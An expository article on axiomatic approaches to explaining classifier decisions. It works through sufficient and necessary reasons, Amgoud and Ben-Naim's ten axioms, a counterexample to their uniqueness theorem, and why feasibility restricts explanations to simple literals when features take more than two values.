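# Axioms for Explaining Classifier Decisions, and the Conflict Between Feasibility and Features with More Than Two Values

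## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, age and employment and return "approve" or "refuse". The classifier may be a decision tree, a neural network or a table of probabilities, and it is often too complicated for anyone to follow. People affected by a decision may still want to know the reason for it. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that some of them may have a legal right to an explanation.

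Formal explainability is the branch of research that gives this "why" an exact meaning. It uses logic to define an explanation as a part of the input that guarantees the output, or a part whose alteration could change the output. Researchers have also stated axioms, which are properties that explanations ought to have, and proved which axioms can hold together. One axiom, feasibility, requires every explanation to be part of an actual input. This restriction does no harm when each feature has only two values. With three or more values, it excludes statements such as "the blood type is A or B", which can be more informative than the explanations it allows.

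### A classifier small enough to print

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use a classifier that sorts patients by whether they are susceptible to a certain disease. Its features are age, blood type and weight. A feature's domain is the set of values it can take. Age has two values (under 55, and 55 or over), blood type has four (A, B, AB and O), and weight has three (under, normal and over). A numerical feature such as age can be given a domain like this by dividing it into intervals. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, points out that this loses no information that a decision tree needs, since two ages between the same thresholds always lead to the same result.

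An instance is an input with one value for every feature, so this classifier has 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 instances. Susan, the patient in Ji and Darwiche's example, is 55 or over, has blood type A and is overweight. Her class is "yes", meaning susceptible. If we keep only the patients of 55 and over, age drops out and 12 instances remain:

| Classifier 1 | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | yes | yes | yes | no |
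| Normal weight | yes | yes | no | no |
| Overweight | yes (Susan) | yes | yes | yes |

The theory treats the classifier as this table. Two programs that fill in the table identically are the same function and have the same explanations, however they work internally. The table grows so quickly with the number of features that 30 features with two values each give more than a billion cells. Cooper and Amgoud recall that checking whether part of an instance guarantees its class is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

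Explanations consist of literals. A simple literal pairs one feature with one value, such as blood type = A. A general literal pairs a feature with a set of permitted values, such as blood type in {A, B}. Ji and Darwiche require the set to include at least one value and exclude at least one, since a literal that permits every value rules nothing out. Blood type then has 14 literals, of which four are simple. A feature with two values has only two literals, both simple, so the distinction matters only for features with more values. Ji and Darwiche use general literals to define what they call general sufficient reasons, but most of the literature uses only simple literals, and many authors simply call them "literals".

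A partial assignment is a set of simple literals in which no feature appears twice. It can be empty, or it can mention every feature, in which case it is an instance. Cooper and Amgoud call the set of instances that contain a partial assignment its coverage. In the table, {blood type = A} covers the three cells of the first column, and {weight = over} covers the four cells of the bottom row. The set containing both literals covers only Susan's cell, and the empty set covers all 12 cells. Adding a literal can only shrink the coverage, so a short explanation applies to more patients than a longer one that contains it.

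### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal part of an instance that guarantees its class. In symbols, let κ be the classifier, x the instance and E a partial assignment. E is a weak sufficient reason for the decision on x when

- E ⊆ x, and
- κ(y) = κ(x) for every instance y such that E ⊆ y.

The word "weak" goes away if no proper subset of E also meets both conditions.

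Susan's instance has four subsets to test. The empty set fails, because it covers the whole table and three cells hold "no". {blood type = A} passes: the first column is "yes" from top to bottom. {weight = over} passes too, since the bottom row is "yes" throughout. The full set {blood type = A, weight = over} also guarantees the class, but it contains smaller sets that do so, and is therefore only a weak sufficient reason. Susan has two sufficient reasons, then, her blood type and her weight, and either would be enough without the other. (In the classifier with all 24 instances, each of them also includes her age.)

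Every decision has at least one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved this for features with two values in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and the argument works in general. The whole instance always guarantees its own class, so one can remove literals one by one until removing any more would break the guarantee. What remains is a sufficient reason, and it can be surprisingly small. Darwiche gives the example of a neural network that classifies 16 × 16 pixel images as the digit 0 or 1. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 form a sufficient reason: any image with those three pixels white gets the class 0, whatever the other 253 look like. This explanation is correct by the definition, though a person may well find it odd.

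Sufficient reasons explain why the classifier chose this class, while necessary reasons explain why it didn't choose another. A necessary reason is a minimal part of the instance that one can change to get a different class. Formally, E ⊆ x is a weak necessary reason if κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for at least one instance y that agrees with x on every feature outside E. As with sufficient reasons, a weak necessary reason is a necessary reason if it is minimal.

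Changing only Susan's weight moves her up the first column, where every cell is "yes". Changing only her blood type moves her along the bottom row, where every cell is also "yes". Changing both can take her to type O and normal weight, where the class is "no", so her only necessary reason in the table is {blood type = A, weight = over}. In the full classifier, her age is another necessary reason, because the classifier returns "no" for every patient under 55. The definition requires only that some change to the named features alters the class, not that every change does.

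Given the complete list of either kind of reason, one can work out the other without consulting the classifier again. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, state that the necessary reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons, and vice versa. For example, {blood type = A} and {weight = over} each guarantee Susan's class, so a necessary reason must contain both literals. Conversely, holding either literal of {blood type = A, weight = over} fixed is enough to preserve her class. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from older results on inconsistent sets of formulas.

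Sufficient and necessary reasons each have several names. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced sufficient reasons as prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations, after the term in logic for a minimal set of literals that makes a formula true. Other authors soon called them "abductive explanations" (AXps), and Darwiche and Hirth chose "sufficient reasons". Necessary reasons were first called contrastive explanations (CXps), and Darwiche and Ji renamed them in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022). Some authors also call them counterfactual explanations, a term that has other uses too.

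Papers use "necessary" in different senses. In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth used "necessary reason" to mean the only sufficient reason for a decision. Susan has no necessary reason in that sense, because she has two sufficient reasons. Authors who take the axiomatic approach have used "necessary" for stronger conditions, in which removing the named part must always change the class. Darwiche and Ji require only that some change to the named part changes the class, and Ignatiev and colleagues list "necessary reason" in this sense as a synonym for contrastive explanation.

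### Explaining one patient or a whole class

Susan wants an explanation of her own result, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier wants to know what makes it return "yes" for any patient. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) studies this second kind of explanation, which is about a class rather than a particular instance. The definition of a sufficient reason stays the same, except that the set of literals no longer has to belong to a particular patient.

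For the class "yes" in the table above, four minimal sets guarantee the class: {blood type = A}, {blood type = B}, {weight = over} and {blood type = AB, weight = under}. Susan's sufficient reasons are the two that are true of her. In general, an instance's sufficient reasons are the minimal sets for its class that are true of that instance. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes the same distinction. Being a prime implicant is a global property of the classifier, while an abductive explanation is local because it must also be true of the instance. Amgoud and Ben-Naim take this as a reason to treat the class first, since explaining an instance means justifying its class. But going from class to instance loses information. For example, Susan's explanation omits the fact that blood type B would also have guaranteed the class.

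### What an axiomatic approach does

The axiomatic approach studies methods of explanation in general rather than adopting one definition for each question. It treats any method as an explainer, a function that takes a question (a classifier together with an instance or a class) and returns a set of explanations. An axiom is a property that an explainer may or may not have, such as returning at least one explanation for every question. Researchers state a list of axioms and prove which of them conflict. For example, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proposes nine axioms for "why not" explainers and identifies seven sets of them that no explainer can satisfy in full. It also proves that these seven sets, together with a few implications between the axioms, account for all the conflicts, so each remaining combination has at least one explainer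 that satisfies it.

The other kind of result is a representation theorem, which describes exactly the explainers that satisfy a given set of axioms. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example for explainers that consult a sample of instances instead of the whole table. The theorem uses two axioms. Feasibility requires an explanation to be part of the instance it explains, and validity requires that no instance in the sample satisfies the explanation but has a different class. An explainer satisfies both axioms if and only if everything it returns is a weak sufficient reason, defined over the sample instead of the full set of instances.

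The proof of this theorem is little more than a comparison of definitions, because the two axioms restate the two conditions for a weak sufficient reason. The theorem is still useful because it shows that any method that satisfies feasibility and validity can return only weak sufficient reasons. If these leave out something that matters, we have to give up an axiom.

The choice of axioms is therefore substantive, and no theorem settles it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys a related family of methods, which give each feature a numerical score. It argues that when two of these methods disagree, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

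### Two classifiers with one explanation

Ji and Darwiche set a second classifier beside the first. It has the same features, and for patients of 55 and over it returns "no" only for those who are underweight and have blood type B or AB:

| Classifier 2 | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | yes | no | no | yes |
| Normal weight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Overweight | yes (Susan) | yes | yes | yes |

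Susan is again a "yes". Every cell in the first column and the bottom row is again "yes", and the empty set is not sufficient because two cells are "no". Her sufficient reasons are therefore still {blood type = A} and {weight = over}, and by the duality her necessary reason is also unchanged.

Yet the classifiers disagree on five of the 12 cells. All five are among the six that neither of Susan's reasons covers, those for patients who are not overweight and do not have blood type A. The classifiers agree on the sixth, for patients of normal weight with type B. Any way of filling in those six cells with "yes" and "no" gives Susan the same two sufficient reasons, provided that at least one cell is "no". There are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways to do this, so her explanation is the same for 63 different classifiers.

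The two classifiers differ in which minimal sets guarantee the class "yes". For classifier 2 these sets are {blood type = A}, {blood type = O}, {weight = over} and {weight = normal}, while classifier 1 has a different list. The difference disappears when we keep only the sets that are true of Susan. Suppose that a friend of hers, also over 55, has blood type O and a normal weight, and reads Susan's explanation to find out what about blood type A mattered. The friend's class is "no" under classifier 1 and "yes" under classifier 2, but Susan's explanation is correct and minimal in both cases.

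## Which axioms have been proposed, and which explainers do they single out?

Amgoud and Ben-Naim explain classes instead of patients, so their explanations include the reasons that Susan's explanation left out. For each class, an explainer returns a set of reasons, each a set of simple literals. Amgoud and Ben-Naim propose ten axioms for these explainers. Some of the axioms lead to explainers that return sufficient conditions for the class, and others lead to explainers that return necessary conditions. They also claim that only one explainer satisfies a particular set of four axioms, but this claim is wrong.

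Earlier papers had tried to say what an explanation should be like. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) treated an explanation as any object computed from the input and the output together, such as a photograph with the decisive region highlighted. They called an explanation valid if one can predict the classifier's output from it, and complete if the information in the input that is independent of the explanation does not help predict the output. They proved that for two classes, valid explanations are also complete, because if the explanation and the leftover information could both predict the output, the two could not be independent. Their framework did not specify what an explanation consists of. In *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, Amgoud (2021) listed seven properties for explanations made of literals, and several of these properties became axioms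 a year later.

### An admission example

Amgoud and Ben-Naim illustrate their axioms with a college-admission classifier that they borrow from Darwiche and Hirth. It has four features with two values each: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, has work experience, and has a high grade point average (GPA). The value 1 means yes and 0 means no. The classifier denies all eight kinds of applicant who failed the exam. For those who passed, it decides as follows:

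| Passed the exam | No work, low GPA | No work, high GPA | Work, low GPA | Work, high GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied before | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| First-time applicant | Deny | Admit | Admit | Admit |

Of the 16 instances, then, seven belong to the class Admit and nine to Deny.

Four of the axioms rely on two definitions about single literals. A literal is relevant to a class if some instance of the class contains it and would leave the class if that one feature had another value. A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it. For example, work = 1 is relevant to Admit, because a first-time applicant who passed the exam with a low GPA gets in only with work experience. It isn't core, because other applicants get in without work experience. The literal exam = 1 is core to Admit. Deny has no core literal, since each of the four features takes both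 values among the nine denied applicants.

Every core literal is relevant. If we change the value of its feature in an instance of the class, the result lacks the literal and so cannot belong to the class.

### The ten axioms

Let κ be a classifier and L(c) the set of reasons that the explainer L returns for the class c. Amgoud and Ben-Naim assume that every class has at least one instance and that every combination of values is possible. Each axiom applies to every classifier and every class:

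| Axiom | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Success | L(c) ≠ ∅ |
| Explainability | ∅ ∉ L(c) |
| Irreducibility | For every E ∈ L(c) and every ℓ ∈ E, there is an instance y with E \ {ℓ} ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ c |
| Feasibility | For every E ∈ L(c), there is an instance y with E ⊆ y and κ(y) = c |
| Representativity | For every instance y with κ(y) = c, there is an E ∈ L(c) with E ⊆ y |
| Relevance | For every E ∈ L(c), every ℓ ∈ E is relevant to c |
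| Coreness | For every E ∈ L(c), every ℓ ∈ E is core to c |
| Exhaustivity | Every literal relevant to c belongs to some E ∈ L(c) |
| Completeness | Every literal core to c belongs to some E ∈ L(c) |
| Coherence | For every class c′ ≠ c, every E ∈ L(c) and every E′ ∈ L(c′), the set E ∪ E′ is inconsistent, meaning that it gives some feature two values |

Success rules out L(c) = ∅, where the explainer returns no reasons. It is motivated by people who need an answer, such as a customer whose loan application a bank has refused. Explainability rules out the empty reason, which mentions no feature and so has no content. An explainer that returns only the empty reason gives L(c) = {∅}, which is easy to confuse with L(c) = ∅.

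Irreducibility requires that a reason contain no unnecessary information. The set {exam = 1, first-time = 1, work = 1} fails as a reason for Admit because we can drop first-time = 1 and the other two literals still apply to no denied applicant. An irreducible reason can still fail to guarantee the class. For example, {exam = 1} is irreducible because dropping its only literal leaves the empty set, which applies to everyone, including denied applicants. But the classifier denies one kind of applicant who passed the exam.

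Amgoud and Ben-Naim think of reasons as causes, and feasibility requires that a cause can occur together with its effect. This rules out {exam = 1, exam = 0}, which no instance contains, and it rules out {exam = 0} as a reason for Admit. (It also rules out general literals, which makes no difference here because every feature has two values.)

Representativity requires the reasons for a class to account for all its instances. It is meant to let someone who has only the reasons reproduce the classifier's predictions, including those for new inputs. The axiom alone doesn't guarantee this, since an explainer that returns {∅} for every class satisfies it. If the explainer also satisfies coherence, each instance contains a reason for its own class and none for any other, so the reasons determine its class.

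Relevance and coreness limit which literals may appear in reasons, while exhaustivity and completeness require certain literals to appear. An explainer satisfies both relevance and exhaustivity exactly when its reasons for a class use all the relevant literals and no others. Coreness and completeness work the same way for core literals. None of the four axioms restricts how literals are grouped into reasons. For example, an explainer could satisfy relevance and exhaustivity by returning {exam = 1}, {first-time = 0}, {work = 1} and {GPA = 1} as four separate reasons for Admit, although none of them alone guarantees admission.

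Coherence is the only axiom that compares the answers to different questions. Amgoud and Lorini (2022), in *Explaining Explanation*, motivate it with a person who doesn't hike "because I'm not on vacation" and hikes "because I don't have a meeting". On a day with neither a vacation nor a meeting, both explanations apply, so at least one is incorrect. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, point out that the axiom also rules out giving the same reason for two classes, or giving one class a reason that contains a reason for another. Minimal sufficient reasons are always coherent when computed from all instances, but may not be when computed from a sample, as Amgoud showed in *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (2021).

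Six of the ten axioms restrict which reasons an explainer may return: explainability, irreducibility, feasibility, relevance, coreness and coherence. An explainer that satisfies one of these still satisfies it after we delete some of its reasons. An explainer that never returns a reason satisfies all six. The other four axioms, success, representativity, exhaustivity and completeness, require an explainer to return reasons, so adding more never violates them. A set of axioms singles out one explainer only if it requires every reason that it does not rule out.

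### Three axioms that force sufficiency

No axiom in the table requires a reason to guarantee its class, but Amgoud and Ben-Naim derive this guarantee from feasibility, representativity and coherence. They claim that if an explainer satisfies all three and E is one of its reasons for the class c, then κ(y) = c for every instance y that contains E.

1. By feasibility, at least one instance contains E, so the claim is about something.
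2. Let c′ be the class of y. By representativity, the explainer returns a reason E′ for c′ such that E′ ⊆ y.
3. The instance y contains both E and E′. Since y has only one value for each feature, E ∪ E′ is consistent.
4. If c′ were different from c, coherence would make E ∪ E′ inconsistent. So c′ = c.

For example, suppose an explainer gives {exam = 1} as a reason for Admit. The classifier denies the first-time applicant who passed the exam but has no work experience and a low GPA, so representativity requires a reason for Deny that is true of this applicant. Coherence requires that reason to conflict with {exam = 1}, which means it must contain exam = 0. No such reason is true of this applicant, who passed the exam, so an explainer that satisfies both axioms cannot give {exam = 1} as a reason for Admit.

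Given representativity and coherence, feasibility is needed only to exclude sets that give a feature two values. Steps 2 to 4 use only the other two axioms and hold for any set of literals. Without feasibility, however, an explainer could add {exam = 1, exam = 0} to its reasons for Admit. No instance contains this set, so it would vacuously guarantee every class, and it would conflict with every reason that mentions the exam.

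The converse also holds. Suppose an explainer returns only consistent sets that guarantee the class, and enough of them that each instance of the class contains at least one. The second condition is representativity. The explainer satisfies feasibility because any of its sets can be extended to a full instance, which belongs to the class because the set guarantees it. It satisfies coherence because if reasons for two different classes had a consistent union, some instance would contain both and belong to both classes, which is impossible. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call these sufficiency explainers, and their representation theorem states that they are exactly the explainers that satisfy feasibility, representativity and coherence.

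Four more axioms come for free:

- **Success** follows from representativity, because every class has an instance.
- **Explainability** holds because the empty set would guarantee the same class for every instance, and there are at least two classes.
- **Exhaustivity** takes one more step. Let ℓ be relevant to c, so that some instance y of c contains ℓ and changing that feature alone takes y out of c. By representativity, y contains a reason for c. If that reason did not include ℓ, the changed instance would contain it too and would still belong to c.
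- **Completeness** follows from exhaustivity, because core literals are relevant.

### All sufficient sets, or only the minimal ones

Amgoud and Ben-Naim examine two sufficiency explainers. The all-abductive explainer returns every consistent set that guarantees the class. For Admit, such a set must contain exam = 1 and at least one of first-time = 0, work = 1 and GPA = 1, and it may contain anything else consistent with these. That gives 19 reasons for Admit and, by a similar count, 29 for Deny. The min-abductive explainer keeps only the minimal sets, three for Admit and two for Deny.

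Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe the classifier by five rules, and they write that the reasons returned by the min-abductive explainer correspond to the preconditions of these rules. In three of the five cases the minimal reason is in fact shorter:

| Class | Precondition of the rule | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | exam = 1, first-time = 0 | exam = 1, first-time = 0 |
| Admit | exam = 1, first-time = 1, work = 1 | exam = 1, work = 1 |
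| Admit | exam = 1, first-time = 1, work = 0, GPA = 1 | exam = 1, GPA = 1 |
| Deny | exam = 1, first-time = 1, work = 0, GPA = 0 | first-time = 1, work = 0, GPA = 0 |
| Deny | exam = 0 | exam = 0 |

Darwiche and Hirth's list of prime implicants for this classifier contains the short versions. The preconditions are longer because exactly one rule applies to each applicant, so each rule must exclude the cases the others cover. Minimal reasons can overlap. For example, an applicant who passed the exam, has applied before, has worked and has a high GPA satisfies all three reasons for Admit.

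The precondition {exam = 1, first-time = 1, work = 1} guarantees admission, but an applicant could wrongly infer from it that being a first-time applicant helps. The literal first-time = 1 is not relevant to Admit, because no admitted applicant would lose their place if they had applied before. An explainer that outputs the five preconditions satisfies feasibility, representativity and coherence but violates irreducibility and relevance.

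An explainer that satisfies the three axioms and irreducibility also satisfies relevance. Let ℓ belong to a reason E for the class c. By irreducibility, some instance z outside c contains the rest of E, and z can't contain ℓ because E guarantees c. Changing one feature of z, to the value ℓ specifies, makes z contain all of E and so moves it into c. Hence ℓ is relevant. The min-abductive explainer therefore satisfies every axiom except coreness.

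### Core literals and the explainers built on them

Coreness leads to a different sort of explanation, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim call a necessary reason. They define a necessity explainer as one that returns only sets of literals that every instance of the class contains, so an applicant who lacks any literal in such a set cannot be in the class. This sense of "necessary reason" is far stronger than the one that applied to Susan, and it concerns the class as a whole. Amgoud and Ben-Naim did not study contrastive explanations because these are dual to the minimal sufficient ones and so, in their view, represent the same concept.

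They define three necessity explainers. The all-counterfactual explainer returns every set of core literals, including the empty one. The min-counterfactual explainer returns the smallest non-empty sets, so each core literal becomes a reason by itself. The max-counterfactual explainer returns a single reason that contains all the core literals. On the admission example they give these answers:

| Explainer | Reasons for Admit | Reasons for Deny |
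|---|---|---|
| All-counterfactual | ∅ and {exam = 1} | ∅ |
| Min-counterfactual | {exam = 1} | none |
| Max-counterfactual | {exam = 1} | ∅ |

These answers are short, but the one for Deny gives the applicant no information, because nine kinds of applicant are denied for different reasons and no literal is common to them all. For Admit, {exam = 1} is useful to know but doesn't show an applicant how to get in.

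The following comparison comes from Amgoud and Ben-Naim's theorems about individual explainers. The all-counterfactual and max-counterfactual explainers share a column because they satisfy the same axioms.

| Axiom | All-abductive | Min-abductive | All- and max-counterfactual | Min-counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explainability | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Irreducibility | no | yes | yes | yes |
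| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representativity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relevance | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Coreness | no | no | yes | yes |
| Exhaustivity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coherence | yes | yes | no | no |

No explainer can satisfy all ten axioms, so no column in the table has "yes" in every row. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state two incompatibilities among the axioms, and the admission example is enough to prove both.

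No explainer can satisfy both exhaustivity and coreness. Exhaustivity requires every relevant literal to appear in some reason, and coreness requires every literal in a reason to be core. Together they require every relevant literal to be core, but GPA = 1 is relevant to Admit and not core to it.

No explainer can satisfy success, explainability and coreness together in this example, because no literal is core to Deny. Success requires the explainer to return a reason for Deny, explainability requires that reason to contain a literal, and coreness requires that literal to be core to Deny.

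The second conflict explains why the necessity explainers differ. When a class has no core literals, the min-counterfactual explainer returns no reason, which violates success, while the other two return the empty reason, which violates explainability. The empty reason also violates coherence, because it is compatible with any reason for any other class. So success, coreness and coherence cannot all hold together either. Amgoud and Ben-Naim do not list this conflict separately, but it follows from their other results.

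According to the paper's abstract, a set of axioms characterises the family of necessity explainers. The theorems in the paper show which axioms each of the three explainers satisfies, but none of them states exactly which explainers belong to the family. A theorem that does so needs only one axiom, since an explainer is a necessity explainer if and only if it satisfies coreness. If every literal of a reason is core, then every instance of the class contains the whole reason. Conversely, if every instance of the class contains the reason, then each of its literals is core. Coreness also implies feasibility, relevance and irreducibility, so adding these three axioms does not narrow the family further.

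In presenting this work, Amgoud and Lorini go further and say that feasibility, relevance, coreness, completeness, success and representativity "uniquely define" an explainer that returns necessary reasons. But the all-counterfactual and max-counterfactual explainers both satisfy all six properties, and they differ on Admit, where one returns two reasons and the other returns one.

### Do four axioms leave only one explainer?

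Amgoud and Ben-Naim make a similar claim for sufficient reasons. In Theorem 6, they state that an explainer satisfies irreducibility, feasibility, representativity and coherence if and only if it is the min-abductive explainer. Their paper does not include a proof. The min-abductive explainer satisfies the four axioms, but other explainers do too. The counterexample below comes from a new check of the theorem, not a published correction, so it includes every step.

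A border post lets in residents who carry an identity card and non-residents who carry a visa. It refuses everyone else:

| | Neither document | Card only | Visa only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Refuse | Enter | Refuse | Enter |
| Non-resident | Refuse | Refuse | Enter | Enter |

Three minimal sets guarantee the class Enter: {resident = 1, card = 1}, {resident = 0, visa = 1} and {card = 1, visa = 1}. The last is sufficient because a traveller with both documents gets in whether resident or not. Another explainer could agree with the min-abductive explainer on every question except this one, where it leaves out {card = 1, visa = 1}.

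- Irreducibility, feasibility and coherence are prohibitions. The min-abductive explainer satisfies them, and deleting a reason cannot break them.
- Representativity requires each of the four cells marked "Enter" to contain one of the remaining reasons. The two cells for residents contain {resident = 1, card = 1}, and the two for non-residents contain {resident = 0, visa = 1}.

This explainer satisfies all four axioms but is not the min-abductive explainer, so the theorem is false as stated. Adding the other axioms on the list would not fix it. Success, explainability, relevance, exhaustivity and completeness follow from the four, so this explainer satisfies them too, and both explainers violate coreness.

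Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a class explanation as any set of sets of literals, so their definition does not require the missing reason. They informally describe a class explanation as "the complete set of reasons", but if the definition required completeness in this sense, the uniqueness result would follow from the definition rather than from the axioms.

An explainer satisfies all four axioms if and only if, for every class, it returns only minimal sufficient sets and these together cover all the instances of the class. As already shown, feasibility, representativity and coherence make every reason sufficient. Irreducibility then makes it minimal, because removing any one literal makes the reason also cover an instance of another class, and removing more literals cannot exclude that instance. Representativity requires the reasons to cover the class. Conversely, any such selection of minimal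 sufficient sets satisfies representativity because it covers the class. It also satisfies the other three axioms, because they only prohibit certain reasons and the full list of minimal sufficient sets satisfies them.

Darwiche and Hirth had already described selections of this kind for features with two values, under the name "prime implicant cover". They call a prime implicant redundant if the cover leaves it out. In the border example, {card = 1, visa = 1} is redundant because it is the consensus of the other two reasons. One of those applies to residents and the other to non-residents, and combining their remaining conditions gives a set that works for both. Ji and Darwiche show that adding a consensus to a list of conditions never changes which instances satisfy the list, even when features have more than two values. Representativity therefore cannot require an explainer to return the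 consensus of reasons it already returns.

How far apart can two explainers be if both satisfy the four axioms? They may have no reason in common for a class. Suppose that three judges vote yes or no, and a classifier assigns the class Split unless the vote is unanimous. Any yes from one judge and no from another guarantees Split, which makes six minimal reasons. One explainer could return these three:

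- judge 1 yes, judge 2 no
- judge 2 yes, judge 3 no
- judge 3 yes, judge 1 no

A different explainer could return the remaining three, which swap yes and no. Each list covers all six split votes. If judge 1 votes yes and the others vote no, the first list attributes the split to judges 1 and 2, and the second to judges 1 and 3. Both explainers satisfy every axiom except coreness.

The problem doesn't arise in the admission example, where the four axioms determine the answer because every minimal reason is indispensable. Each one covers some applicant that no other minimal reason covers. For example, only {exam = 1, work = 1} covers the first-time applicant who passed the exam and has work experience but a low GPA. The other two reasons for Admit and both reasons for Deny are indispensable in the same way.

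Leaving out a redundant reason can make an unbiased decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as ethnicity, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. Suppose that residence is protected, and consider a resident with both documents, whose sufficient reasons are {resident = 1, card = 1} and {card = 1, visa = 1}. The second reason doesn't mention residence, so the decision is unbiased, and a non-resident with both documents would get in too. If that reason were left out, only {resident = 1, card = 1} would remain, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the decision was biased. Darwiche and Hirth warn that the 2018 algorithm of Shih, Choi and Darwiche for finding sufficient reasons is based on covers and may miss some of them.

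The obvious repair is to require the explainer to return every minimal sufficient set. With this requirement, the four axioms do single out the min-abductive explainer, since they prohibit returning any other set. Amgoud and colleagues used a similar requirement in 2024 for their sample-based explainers. Their version, which they also call completeness, requires an explainer to return every part of the instance that no sampled instance of another class contains. Together with feasibility and validity, it fixes a unique explainer. Their theorem about minimal reasons has no such requirement, and they state it more cautiously than the 2022 theorem. Under it, everything the explainer returns is a minimal reason, but the explainer need not return every minimal reason.

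Their completeness axiom is too strong to repair the 2022 theorem. An explainer that must return every sufficient part of an instance must also return the whole instance, including its unnecessary literals, which violates irreducibility. The added axiom would have to be limited to the minimal sufficient parts, and that comes close to writing the definition of the min-abductive explainer into the axioms.

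## Why does feasibility allow only simple explanations?

Every feature in the admission and border examples has two values, but Amgoud and Ben-Naim's definitions let a feature have two or more. Ji and Darwiche remark in a footnote that the 2022 axioms allow features with more than two values, "yet Axiom 4 (feasibility) implies that explanations must be simple". The footnote contains no proof. The proof takes only a few lines, and it also shows that the notation for literals is a second obstacle to general explanations, besides feasibility.

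### Two values for one feature

In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's notation a literal pairs a feature with exactly one value, so no literal means "blood type A or B". A reason, however, can be any set of literals, even one that gives the same feature two values. One might therefore try to write "A or B" as the set {blood type = A, blood type = B}. Their definitions accept this set as a reason, and feasibility then rejects it:

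1. Let E be a reason for the class c. By feasibility, some instance y of class c has E ⊆ y.
2. An instance has exactly one value for each feature, so y contains only one literal about blood type.
3. Since E is part of y, it contains at most one literal about blood type too.

The same argument works for every feature, so E gives a single value to each feature it mentions. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state this result themselves as the property that feasibility makes every reason consistent. They see it as a safeguard against contradictions, whereas Ji and Darwiche see it as a restriction on what an explanation can express.

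Both are right, because the set can be read in two ways. If "and" joins all its values, the set describes a patient who has both blood type A and B, and no such patient exists. If "or" joins values of the same feature, the set describes six of the 12 patients in the table for classifier 1. The two readings agree whenever a set gives each feature only one value.

Dropping feasibility would not make the "or" reading available, because the rest of the framework also uses "and". Read with "and", {blood type = A, blood type = B} and {blood type = A, blood type = O} are both contradictory, so each vacuously guarantees every class. Read with "or", the first guarantees "yes" for patients of 55 and over, but the second does not, because the classifier returns "no" for those of normal weight with type O. Without feasibility, the framework would accept both sets, even though only the first makes a true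 "or" statement.

Even if we change the notation to allow the general literal blood type in {A, B}, feasibility still excludes it, because feasibility uses the subset relation, which tests only whether a literal appears in the instance. Susan's instance contains the literal blood type = A, which implies that her type is A or B, but it does not contain the general literal. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) draws the same distinction for a patient with HR = Normal, whose instance implies the literal HR in {Normal, High} but does not contain it.

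There are thus four cases:

| A literal can hold | With feasibility | Without feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One value | Simple explanations | Simple explanations, plus contradictory sets that apply to nobody |
| A set of values | Simple explanations | Simple and general explanations |

Only the bottom right-hand cell contains general explanations, so one has to change both the notation and the axiom to get them.

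Some methods have in effect made both changes. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from a sufficient reason, in which each feature may take only the instance's own value, and adds other values as long as the class is still guaranteed. For Susan, blood type = A would expand to blood type in {A, B} but no further, because patients of normal weight with type AB or O get "no". The sufficient reason satisfies feasibility, but adding the first value violates it. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) does something similar for numbers, starting from part of the instance and widening each value into a range.

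### One name for two axioms

The footnote is about the 2022 version of feasibility. The versions from 2024 and 2026 have the same name but are about a particular instance. They also start from a narrower definition of an explanation:

| | 2022 | 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the explainer explains | A class | The decision on one instance x |
| What can be an explanation before any axiom applies | Any set of simple literals | Any partial assignment |
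| Feasibility | E ⊆ y for some instance y of the class | E ⊆ x |
| {blood type = A, blood type = B} | Violates feasibility | Not a partial assignment |
| {blood type = B} as a reason for "yes" | Satisfies feasibility | Violates feasibility if x is Susan |

In the later papers, explanations are partial assignments, which mention each feature at most once, so they are simple by definition and the derivation above is unnecessary. Even an explainer that violated feasibility would return simple explanations. Amgoud and colleagues list feasibility among their new axioms in 2024, although the 2022 list has an axiom of that name. This makes sense because the 2022 version rules out contradictions and reasons that are true of no member of the class, whereas the later version rules out anything that is not true of the individual.

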